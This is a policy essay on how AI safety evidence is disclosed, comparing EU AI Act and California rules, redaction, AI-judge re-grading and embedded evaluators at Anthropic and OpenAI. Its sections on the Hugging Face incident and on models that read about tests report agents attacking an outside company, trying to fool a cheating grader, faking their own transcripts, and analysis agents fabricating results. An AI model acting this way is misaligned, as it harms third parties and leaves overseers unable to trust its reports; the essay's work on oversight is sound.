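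Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's powers as an escalating sequence that starts with requests for information. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explained. The Commission can now also order recalls. For models on the market before August 2025, PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives an enforcement date of August 2027.

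The Commission can properly review a company's secrecy claims once it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine. It can then demand reasons for each claim, a version of the document with redactions clearly marked, and a short description of each redaction. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose information if it finds an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company a week to object. These rules are much stricter than the Code's publication measure, but they apply only to documents obtained for those proceedings, and many of them exist so that an accused company can see the evidence against it.

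### Asking for a Model Report

A member of the public can also ask the Commission for a Model Report. Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents, covers documents that EU institutions receive as well as those they write. The AI Act contains no exclusion as broad as California's, which removes reports to Cal OES from the state's public records law entirely, so a request has at least some chance of success.

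Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* reports that internal Commission rules adopted in December 2024 limit document requests to EU citizens and to people or organisations based in a member state. Applicants write to the Commission, identify the document they want and should get an answer within 15 working days. Carvalho used this route to ask the AI Office which civil society groups had taken part in drafting the Code.

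A request for a Model Report could fail at the outset if the Commission doesn't hold a copy. The regulation covers documents in an institution's possession, while the Code requires signatories to give the AI Office "access", which they can provide through a link or a secure channel. If officials only read the report on a company's server, the Commission might argue that it has nothing to release. The 2024 rules strengthen that argument by narrowing what counts as a document the Commission holds.

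If the Commission holds the report, it must refuse access to any part whose disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". If it isn't clear whether a part should be released, the Commission must consult the company, but the company cannot veto disclosure. A refused applicant can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court.

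The public-interest override is limited. *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure* (Wyatt, 2019) criticises how the EU's top court has interpreted it. The override doesn't apply to passages whose release would harm public security, such as details of how a model helped with a weapons request. The courts also defer to the institutions on the public-security exception. Statewatch's *Case Law Summary* quotes a ruling that limits judges to checking procedure, reasons, facts, manifest errors and misuse of powers.

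The closest precedent is a journalist's request in September 2023 for the first risk assessment that the social media platform X produced under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), the Commission refused without assessing the report individually. It presumed that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests and its own investigation, and later argued that it couldn't judge what was commercially sensitive. It also called the journalist's interest in scrutinising X a private one.

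The Ombudsman rejected all of this and found maladministration. It said that an institution must consult the company where necessary and then make its own assessment, and that public scrutiny of serious risks is plainly a public interest. *X's DSA risk assessment*, a request for X's report published on AsktheEU, made a similar point by comparing the report to a health inspector's report on a restaurant. But the Ombudsman can't force the Commission to release anything, and the Commission still hadn't changed its position when the case closed in May 2026, more than two and a half years after the request. X had published a redacted version in the meantime, and the Commission said it hadn't contested the redactions.

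Someone asking for a Model Report would have a harder case. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the DSA's requirement that platforms publish their risk assessments, which meant X couldn't expect to keep the whole report secret. The AI Act doesn't require providers to publish Model Reports, and Article 78 protects them. The Commission would probably presume that they are confidential, as it now does for documents in DSA proceedings. Privacy International found that the Commission also presumes confidentiality for some kinds of file where the courts haven't yet recognised such a presumption.

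The applicant's best argument would be that the Code provides for a public summary, so some of the contents can't be secret. The Ombudsman's reasoning about public interest would also apply, since she cited the fast development of AI tools as a reason for timely access to information about risks. A narrow request would probably do better than one for the whole report. For instance, the description of how a company scored its evaluations would show whether an AI judge graded them. It would be hard to argue that this fact alone is commercially sensitive.

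### California and the EU compared

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The public gets transparency reports; Cal OES gets internal-use summaries and incident reports | The AI Office gets Model Reports and incident reports; the public gets a summary if and insofar as necessary |
| Depth | Summaries, with no minimum level of detail | For the AI Office, all relevant results and at least five random samples per evaluation, with more on request; for the public, high-level descriptions |
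| Redaction ground | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or compliance with law, where necessary | In the public version, protection of safeguards and sensitive commercial information; in the AI Office's version, national security law only |
| Who reviews a redaction | Nobody in advance; the Attorney General could challenge one in court | Nobody in advance; the AI Office can compare versions, and the Commission rules on secrecy claims in access requests and formal proceedings |

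## The case for publishing the evidence itself

Neither California nor the EU gives the public the underlying record of a safety test. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks developers and outside evaluators should publish as much of it as they can. She writes about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, and she thinks the science of that risk has barely begun. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, standard tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the model to game them.

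Cotra therefore thinks that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature. An auditor can only verify a claim that is precise enough to be wrong, and she finds the companies' claims too vague for that. She would rather see developers and investigators produce much more concrete evidence and publish it, as scientists do. Readers would still have to trust evaluators to report honestly what they saw, but could judge the hard scientific questions for themselves.

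An official with the full record of Anthropic's behavioural audit could confirm that Anthropic had averaged the scores from its sessions correctly. But informed people disagree about whether those sessions are a good measure of misalignment, and one official's private answer wouldn't settle the question.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, makes a similar argument in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Greenblatt wants companies to publish a report that compiles the evidence on catastrophic risk and discusses the biggest problems with their own practices.

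### What rivals would learn

Cotra expects publication to help developers learn from each other. To try out a competitor's safety method, a company needs enough detail to reproduce it on its own systems. Sharing that detail privately is legally and socially awkward, and she says attempts to do so have proved very difficult. Researchers instead read other companies' papers, system cards and risk reports, but these seldom give enough detail about practical problems such as monitoring.

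One objection is that rivals would learn other things too, since a full account of how a company trains a model to behave well may reveal a lot about how it trains models in general. In the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project accept this and propose opening nearly all algorithms, experiments and training runs to the public at once, as part of a US-China deal. Their main reason is that governments and companies would make better decisions. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra finds the idea attractive but concedes that it would nearly wipe out the companies' intellectual property and give away a large part of the US lead over China. She expects a more limited system built on outside auditing.

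The objection is a strong reason to withhold training methods, and Cotra accepts redactions to protect them, but it is a weak reason to withhold failure rates, which are also hard to defend as trade secrets. The case for withholding a judge model's grading instructions falls somewhere in between, but a rival that copied them would be improving its safety testing, which Cotra would count as a gain.

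### What outsiders would notice

Cotra also wants scientists outside the companies to take part in setting safety standards, which they can't do well while they know so much less than the companies' staff. Outside scientists would bring a fresh perspective and different incentives, because a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they stand to gain much less than employees do from faster development.

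Cotra's essay on total transparency describes what is lost when only a few people see the evidence. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR sent a questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had to show that each question was obviously linked to the risk of misalignment, so it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. For months afterwards, only a small group at METR could discuss all the answers. Once METR could talk to more people, they raised considerations that the small group had missed. Officials under a duty of confidence would face much the same problem, since they couldn't show a puzzling transcript to whoever would understand it best.

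By one broad measure, voluntary disclosure is getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave AI companies an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The index covers much more than safety testing, so it is only indirect evidence about safety reporting. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and the index interprets this as a sign that they want to avoid a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. A better score wouldn't guarantee better science. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting test results, warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of a rigorous test.

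### Re-grading a model's judgment

Cotra doesn't single out evidence produced by AI, but her argument applies especially strongly to scores based on a judge model's judgment, because the way to test a judgment is to have someone else make it again.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidential inversion" in AI research. Scientists can usually rerun a routine result on a public benchmark, because the code and test set are available, but they can almost never rerun the tests behind a claim that a model is safe enough to release, even though far more depends on that claim. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require authors who make such claims to supply their prompts, grading instructions, judge specifications and model versions.

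To check an AI-run audit, researchers can re-grade it by scoring the existing transcripts again with another judge or with people, or rerun it by generating new sessions from the same prompts. Re-grading shows whether the judge was reliable, while a rerun also shows whether the original sessions were typical. Outsiders couldn't rerun Anthropic's audit exactly, because one of its investigators was a variant of Mythos 5 without safeguards. They could re-grade it if they had the transcripts and the judge's instructions.

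Re-grading needn't be a huge job. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used an AI judge to score how models respond to harmful requests worded in different ways. Its researchers then had a second judge, from another company, score 250 of the responses again. A person also labelled 185 responses without seeing the first judge's labels. The person and the judge agreed closely on which responses were unsafe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

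kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters in safety testing because bad behaviour is often rare. Suppose people would fail 5% of transcripts and a judge passes every transcript. The judge agrees with people 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0. A developer that published only the 95% figure would mislead readers, even though the figure is accurate.

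One good kappa doesn't show that a judge is reliable on every kind of behaviour. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared judges with each other and with themselves, and found that their disagreement varied with the criterion and the type of harm. Readers therefore can't apply a standard correction to a published score, and need a re-grade of the particular behaviour they care about.

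Some of what a re-grader needs would be easy to publish. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting template for AI judges, covers the judge's model family, version, size, date of access and sampling settings (which control how much its answers vary), and all the final prompts. Transcripts are much bulkier and more sensitive, but re-grading is impossible without them.

A regulator's private approval can't replace publication. If the AI Office read Anthropic's transcripts, agreed with the judge and kept its reasons confidential, other researchers would have nothing to test and would have to trust the AI Office instead of Anthropic. But some evidence is too dangerous to publish, such as transcripts of a model helping with a biological weapon. In those cases, Vishwarupe and colleagues would let a confidential panel examine the material and publish a statement on whether it was adequate. The claim would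 then have strong but qualified support. If even the panel couldn't see the material, the developer could mention the result but not use it to justify a release. This seems logically right to me, because a conclusion shouldn't be stronger than the independently checked evidence behind it.

### METR's partial publication

Publication would also let people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator gives only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a developer can get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. A report that Cotra helped write tests how much an evaluator can do in practice.

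In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was far too much to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis and produced much of the report's evidence. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack.

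METR published a lot about how it did the work. The report describes twelve automated searches for particular behaviours, prints many of the patterns used to sort the messages by type, and discloses that METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits. It also lists mistakes by the analysis agents. One overlooked a large amount of data when making an early chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR couldn't rule out that the agents had lied.

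METR did not publish its prompts or code, and its public report included excerpts instead of full transcripts. OpenAI limited that report to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the remaining quotations and marked the paraphrases.

Cotra thinks a careful reader's interpretation of the report is about as good as her own. That is a bit generous. METR says different prompts could have reduced many of the agents' problems, so the missing prompts could affect how much a reader should trust the results.

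The investigation contains a good example of replication. To estimate how much of the attack its early set of about 285 transcripts covered, METR had an agent trace a random sample of messages back to their writers. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent found the writers of three in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully and found the writers of six, including three the agent had missed. OpenAI then repeated the analysis with around 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It later gave METR a much fuller set, from which METR learned that agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts.

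This strongly supports re-checking AI-run analysis but gives weaker support for publication, because the company under investigation did the re-check in private, using data nobody else had.

### Would developers stop looking?

A developer that must publish whatever it finds may investigate less thoroughly or keep outsiders away. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR acknowledged that the report might discourage developers from inviting researchers in after future incidents. It said this concern affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions in METR's November assessment of Anthropic but accepted them as a condition of having the report at all.

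Lawyers may add to the reluctance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that incident reports and board minutes may become open to legal demands once a company shares them with an evaluator. It still recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports, including the supporting evidence, at least every quarter, and that developers have only a narrow right to redact.

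Some evidence suggests that developers avoid reporting bad news. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that their reporting is weak in areas where bad results could hurt their reputation or attract regulators, with scores near zero on environmental impact, privacy and labour. The study wasn't about catastrophic risk, and it attributes part of the gap to a shortage of good tests and staff. It also covers reporting that is largely voluntary, so secrecy would not solve the problem.

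The objection defeats a rule that makes companies publish every test but lets them choose which tests to run. It has less force if somebody else decides what gets tested, as is partly the case under the EU's Code, or if companies must record incidents whether or not they look bad. METR proposed systematic incident logs in July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Vishwarupe and colleagues address the incentive differently, by tying disclosure to a company's safety claims. A company that hasn't looked for a danger would have no evidence to support a claim that the danger is absent.

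### Models that have read about the test

Future models may learn from published evidence how developers test them. Something like this happened in the Hugging Face incident, where the agents had read the paper that introduced the hacking test and concluded from it that a grader would check their transcripts for cheating. They put enormous effort into finding ways to fool that check, which, as far as METR understands, OpenAI hadn't implemented.

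Most of the underlying record, such as the judge's version number or how often people disagreed with it, would give a model little or no help in recognising a test. Grading instructions would help more, and transcripts would reveal the scenarios themselves. Developers could publish transcripts from retired scenarios and withhold those from current ones, or release similar examples in their place, which Vishwarupe and colleagues allow for datasets. But a developer may use the same scenarios for several models in a row. The public would then not see the transcripts behind a release decision until long after the release, and until then only people under a duty of confidence could check them.

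## The case for letting developers redact while outside evaluators look

Outside evaluators can check sensitive evidence without the developer publishing it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of its safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

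The best argument for letting developers redact while outside evaluators look is that an evaluator working inside the company can check things that no reader of a published report could. Anthropic, for example, searched 481 million transcripts for signs that Claude had broken into outside systems. Nobody could read that many, and Anthropic would have to vet them before publication. An evaluator with access similar to an employee's could draw a random sample from the 98% that the first filter set aside, look for missed break-ins, and ask the engineers why they had built the filter that way.

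Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about whether a company's monitors cover every model it uses internally, or how staff respond to a warning, and publishing more of their results wouldn't change that.

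### Three reasons for secrecy

The most widely accepted reason for redaction is to prevent misuse. Automated audits generate a lot of dangerous material, because the transcript of a successful session may contain a working attack. This justifies redacting prompts that defeat safeguards, answers that would help someone build a weapon, and details of unfixed software flaws. It also justifies redacting specific weaknesses in a company's oversight that a malicious employee or outsider could exploit. It doesn't justify redacting the share of attacks that succeeded, the judge's version number, or how often people disagreed with the judge.

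Competition is another reason to let developers redact. Anthropic cites computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. A score for flattery contains almost none of this, but a transcript of Claude working on Anthropic's own code contains a lot, as does a model's analysis of which training changes led to better behaviour.

Publishing evidence can also contaminate tests, because later models may learn from it how to pass. This risk applies to scenarios, grading instructions and detailed accounts of which bad behaviour the monitors missed. Anthropic's redaction policy doesn't list contamination as a reason to redact, but its list is explicitly incomplete, and a developer could probably redact such material on public safety grounds.

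These reasons differ in how far they justify keeping evidence from evaluators as well as the public. Test contamination hardly justifies it, since a transcript that an evaluator reads on a company computer doesn't reach the internet. Misuse justifies it only if the evaluator might leak or lose the material, which is a real risk. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried to reach internal data through an exposed part of its systems in May. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the evidence on their own machines.

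Competitive concerns are harder to deal with, because an evaluator who learns a training method will still know it if they later work for a rival. They are therefore the most likely reason to limit what evaluators themselves may see.

### Anthropic's rules on redaction and review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's experts draft each report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval. The policy doesn't name who decides on individual redactions, so those two are presumably responsible.

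Anthropic says it will aim to minimise redactions. It may redact for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy, and it can add other reasons. It promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and to try to give a brief justification, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

At least 200 employees receive the full report, and other staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. The policy relies on the people with the full text to object if the public version leaves out too much, and staff can report violations anonymously. It is hard to mislead the public when at least 200 people know what the full report contains. But all of them work for the company, and an employee who wasn't involved in an AI-run audit may not know what the full report omitted.

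External reviewers get more than the public does. Anthropic may remove material from their copy only to comply with legal prohibitions or protect its legal rights, and it expressly rules out redacting something merely because it is sensitive or might leak. Reviewers then publish their view of the report's reasoning and of the redactions. They must address:

- the general nature and extent of the redactions
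- whether they agree with the stated reasons
- whether the redactions balance Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's
- whether anything redacted matters to their disagreements with the report

Reviewers can't reveal confidential information, but Anthropic otherwise doesn't restrict what they publish, including complaints about how it treated them. METR (2026) worked this way in March, when it reviewed the unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions on four criteria.

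The policy requires a full external review only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions leave a reader unable to "meaningfully assess" whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if, plausibly because of automation, AI progress has doubled in speed or Anthropic expects it to.

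Anthropic thus has a large say in whether the duty applies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If a company and a well-informed evaluator can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, the company shouldn't be the only one to decide when a review is compulsory.

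The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee Anthropic, partly addresses this. It receives the full report and the internal feedback on it, must approve the choice of external reviewers, and can demand a public or private review at any time. It can also declare a report significantly redacted even if the chief executive disagrees. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks that rivals already create, both the Trust and the board must approve the report. But the Trust doesn't approve each redaction, and the policy doesn't let it order Anthropic to restore a passage.

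Reviewers may also finish too late to affect a decision. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It hopes that reviews will eventually happen before the board considers the report, but doesn't promise this.

A bigger weakness, at least for AI-produced evidence, is that even an unredacted report may give the average score from thousands of sessions without including the sessions themselves. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering reviewers' questions, and in practice it has supplied more than the policy requires. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of the February report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. These materials did not include the underlying record, which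 an evaluator would need broader access to examine.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Embedded evaluators are supposed to get that access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outsiders ongoing "employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge.

In October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six also have company equipment and office space. Anthropic can't veto METR's risk assessments. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

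OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving four organisations, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models. The nonprofit Transluce will examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice.

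Transluce's task is the closest to checking AI-produced evidence. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, safety documentation and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. That could be enough to re-grade some results. But the project lasts only six weeks, and OpenAI must approve the staff and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce warns that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

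| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Almost the same as Anthropic's own risk team | Limited to each agreed project |
| Power to block findings | No veto over METR's risk assessments | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models; Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions under the October announcement; any non-public information in METR's November review | Intellectual property and other non-public information; under Apollo's terms, not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
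| Disclosure of redactions | METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Transluce may say if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions; Apollo may explain how redactions affected its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

METR's right to disclose redactions comes from the approach to transparency it published in October. According to the redaction statement at the start of METR's November review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and the review describes every redaction important to its conclusions. That power is much broader than the "narrow" one in Anthropic's announcement. The difference may be because the review was part of a separate high-access assessment, but a company with so broad a right could remove nearly all the evidence from a report without vetoing it.

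Evaluators' right to disclose that material was redacted is one of the most valuable terms in these agreements. If METR discloses that a conclusion depends heavily on deleted material, readers know how much they are taking on trust. Without that disclosure, they might mistake a weakly supported conclusion for a well-supported one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI approved or refused, and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions.

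Some of OpenAI's other restrictions are easier to defend than others. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation of the rule on conversations with staff. For example, if an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it may also keep out true statements for which no record exists.

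The ban on results about internal-only models is harder to justify. Companies use their newest models internally before anyone else can, and Apollo argues that some of the most serious risks of losing control arise then. Redaction could protect particular secrets about an unreleased model without suppressing every result. The ban isn't uniform across the pilot, since one of Apollo's planned reports will cover internal deployment. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see them.

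OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay makes sense while the company fixes a flaw that attackers could use. It makes much less sense when the problem is an unreliable AI judge, because customers may already be using a model that the judge approved.

### The company being judged sets the terms

All these terms come from agreements with the company under evaluation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the discussions. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". The story shows that a contract may give evaluators much less independence than a company has publicly promised. It doesn't prove that either company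 kept all the control it asked for, because the negotiations were moving quickly and Anthropic announced METR's terms two days after the story appeared.

Even under the final terms, Anthropic kept considerable control over some evaluators. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, notes that Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports. OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

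The OpenAI pilot also fell short of what Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz agrees, but he welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose good partners. He is less convinced by the Goodfire project, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and says it looks a lot like contract work.

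Some critics reject the whole arrangement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to AI company staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but the comparison leaves out the most important part, which is that a bank can't remove its supervisor.

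METR has supplied some of the best evidence for this criticism. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with companies influenced the project. METR offered the companies a "silent exit option" and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. Even an honest evaluator can go easy on a company if it wants to be invited back.

Money can create the same problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce avoids part of the problem by accepting no payment for the OpenAI pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It still depends on OpenAI for access, and the two have discussed a larger assessment in 2027.

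Developers can reasonably reply that no law forced either company to admit these evaluators, and that an evaluator working under imperfect terms can find problems that someone without access would never see. METR was also free to publish its unflattering account of its own caution. If a company redacts too much, evaluators can disclose that their findings depend on the redacted text, or refuse to continue. Using several evaluators makes it harder for a company to rely on a single friendly one.

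That is a good case for having embedded evaluators, but a weaker one for letting the company choose them and decide what they may publish. An evaluator who has to refuse future work to protest a redaction loses that work, while the company can look for someone else. It would help if another body paid the evaluators and settled disputes over redactions. OpenAI's evaluators can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which is better than letting managers decide, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

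### Is competition a safety reason?

The companies' most disputed reason for redacting material is that it would help competitors. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, described material redacted from a METR report as both "highly commercially sensitive" and able to accelerate other developers. Commercial sensitivity is about Anthropic's business, but accelerating other developers could concern everybody if faster progress leaves less time to make models safe.

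Anthropic's policy offers a safety argument for keeping training methods secret. In it, Anthropic warns that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. On this view, giving a powerful training method to a careless rival could be dangerous even if it did Anthropic no harm. But any company can believe it is more careful than its rivals, and OpenAI could use the same argument to keep secrets from Anthropic.

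One version of the argument doesn't assume that anyone is especially careful. If a method makes AI research much faster, spreading it speeds up the whole industry. But Anthropic would keep using the method, so secrecy slows only its competitors and increases its lead. Anthropic has publicly called for slower development, so its concern about speed may well be sincere, but it still benefits commercially from the secrecy, and outsiders can't infer its motive from the redaction.

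It is more useful to look at what a rival could do with the redacted passage. Publishing a recipe for training a more capable model could increase danger and cost the company money, so there are both safety and commercial reasons to redact it. The price a company pays for computing is mostly a commercial matter. A better way to catch an AI judge's mistakes might also be a valuable secret, but a rival who copied it would probably make its own models safer, which is a reason to publish it.

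Deciding what to redact is often hard. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For instance, an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research may rest on internal measurements that also reveal which methods work. The company could publish the estimate and withhold the measurements from the public, but an evaluator would need to see the measurements to check the estimate.

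Competition can also limit who does the evaluating. According to Reuters, the companies discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These are sensible ways to keep secrets from moving between companies, and better than hiding the evidence from evaluators. But few people are qualified to do this work, and such restrictions can make it harder for them to gain experience inside several companies, which would make them more likely to notice when one has unusually weak tests.

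Anthropic's policy puts training methods, trade secrets and "other confidential business information" under the single heading of intellectual property, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic is worried about a dangerous acceleration or about its profits. Anthropic could say which, and the external reviewer, who can read the redacted passage, could say whether the danger is plausible.

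## Full records for officials and a redacted summary for the public

Supporters of tiered disclosure want officials to receive the full record in confidence and the public to receive a summary, redacted only where publication would help a rival or an attacker. A developer has less reason to hide a training method from the government than from its competitors, because officials don't sell AI models. Attackers can't use a transcript that stays on a secure government computer. Embedded evaluators may see much of the same material, but only by agreement with the company. The company couldn't cancel officials' access if the law gave them a right to it.

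*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early version of this idea, called "differential disclosure". Only governments would receive details of how a company trains and uses its models, such as the data, computing and training objectives. Other developers and independent experts would also receive information about risks and safeguards, but developers would have to contribute information to get any. A report on a dangerous incident, for example, would describe what the model did but not its architecture or training methods. Kolt and colleagues point out that aviation regulators can already make sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and that financial regulators have privileged access to new financial products.

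They concede that the categories overlap, since a technique for aligning a model is both a safeguard and part of what makes the model useful. Similarly, if a company uses an AI judge's grading instructions to test a finished model and also to reward a model during training, the instructions are both safety evidence and a training method.

The general public isn't a recipient in this scheme. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 gave the public a much larger role. The group agreed that companies can give the government sensitive commercial information "at little risk" if the government keeps it secure. But it thought policy should often favour public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a technology's harms, and governments have limited resources.

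The group cites past cases of companies that knew more than they admitted. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. These cases are good reasons for somebody outside a company to see its internal research, but weaker reasons to show it only to officials. A health official with confidential access to the tobacco files might have insisted on a stronger warning than the single line that cigarette packets carried from 1966, but smokers still couldn't have read the evidence themselves.

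More recent proposals focus on how companies use AI before releasing it. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the federal government more information about AI's role in developing new models.

### Whether officials get the record or a longer summary

Supporters of tiered disclosure differ on what officials should receive. Kolt and colleagues would give them the code and data behind a safety evaluation, which comes close to the underlying record. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends high-level summaries for the public. Regulators and trusted third parties would receive more sensitive details, such as which employees can use an internal model, through secure channels that auditors already use.

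*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a "disclosure ladder" with four levels, from public to restricted. At the most open level, researchers publish their code, evaluation pipeline, overall results and any data they can legally release. At the next level, they remove model weights, details of attacks and prompts that would reveal dangerous capabilities. The ladder also allows sharing with people such as red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, under agreed disclosure rules. It aims to separate evidence about a model from the means of reproducing what the model can do. For Anthropic's behavioural audit, this would probably mean publishing the analysis code and the rate at which people disagreed with the judge, while withholding any transcript that contains a working cyberattack. That would give the public far more than SB 53 or the EU's Code guarantees.

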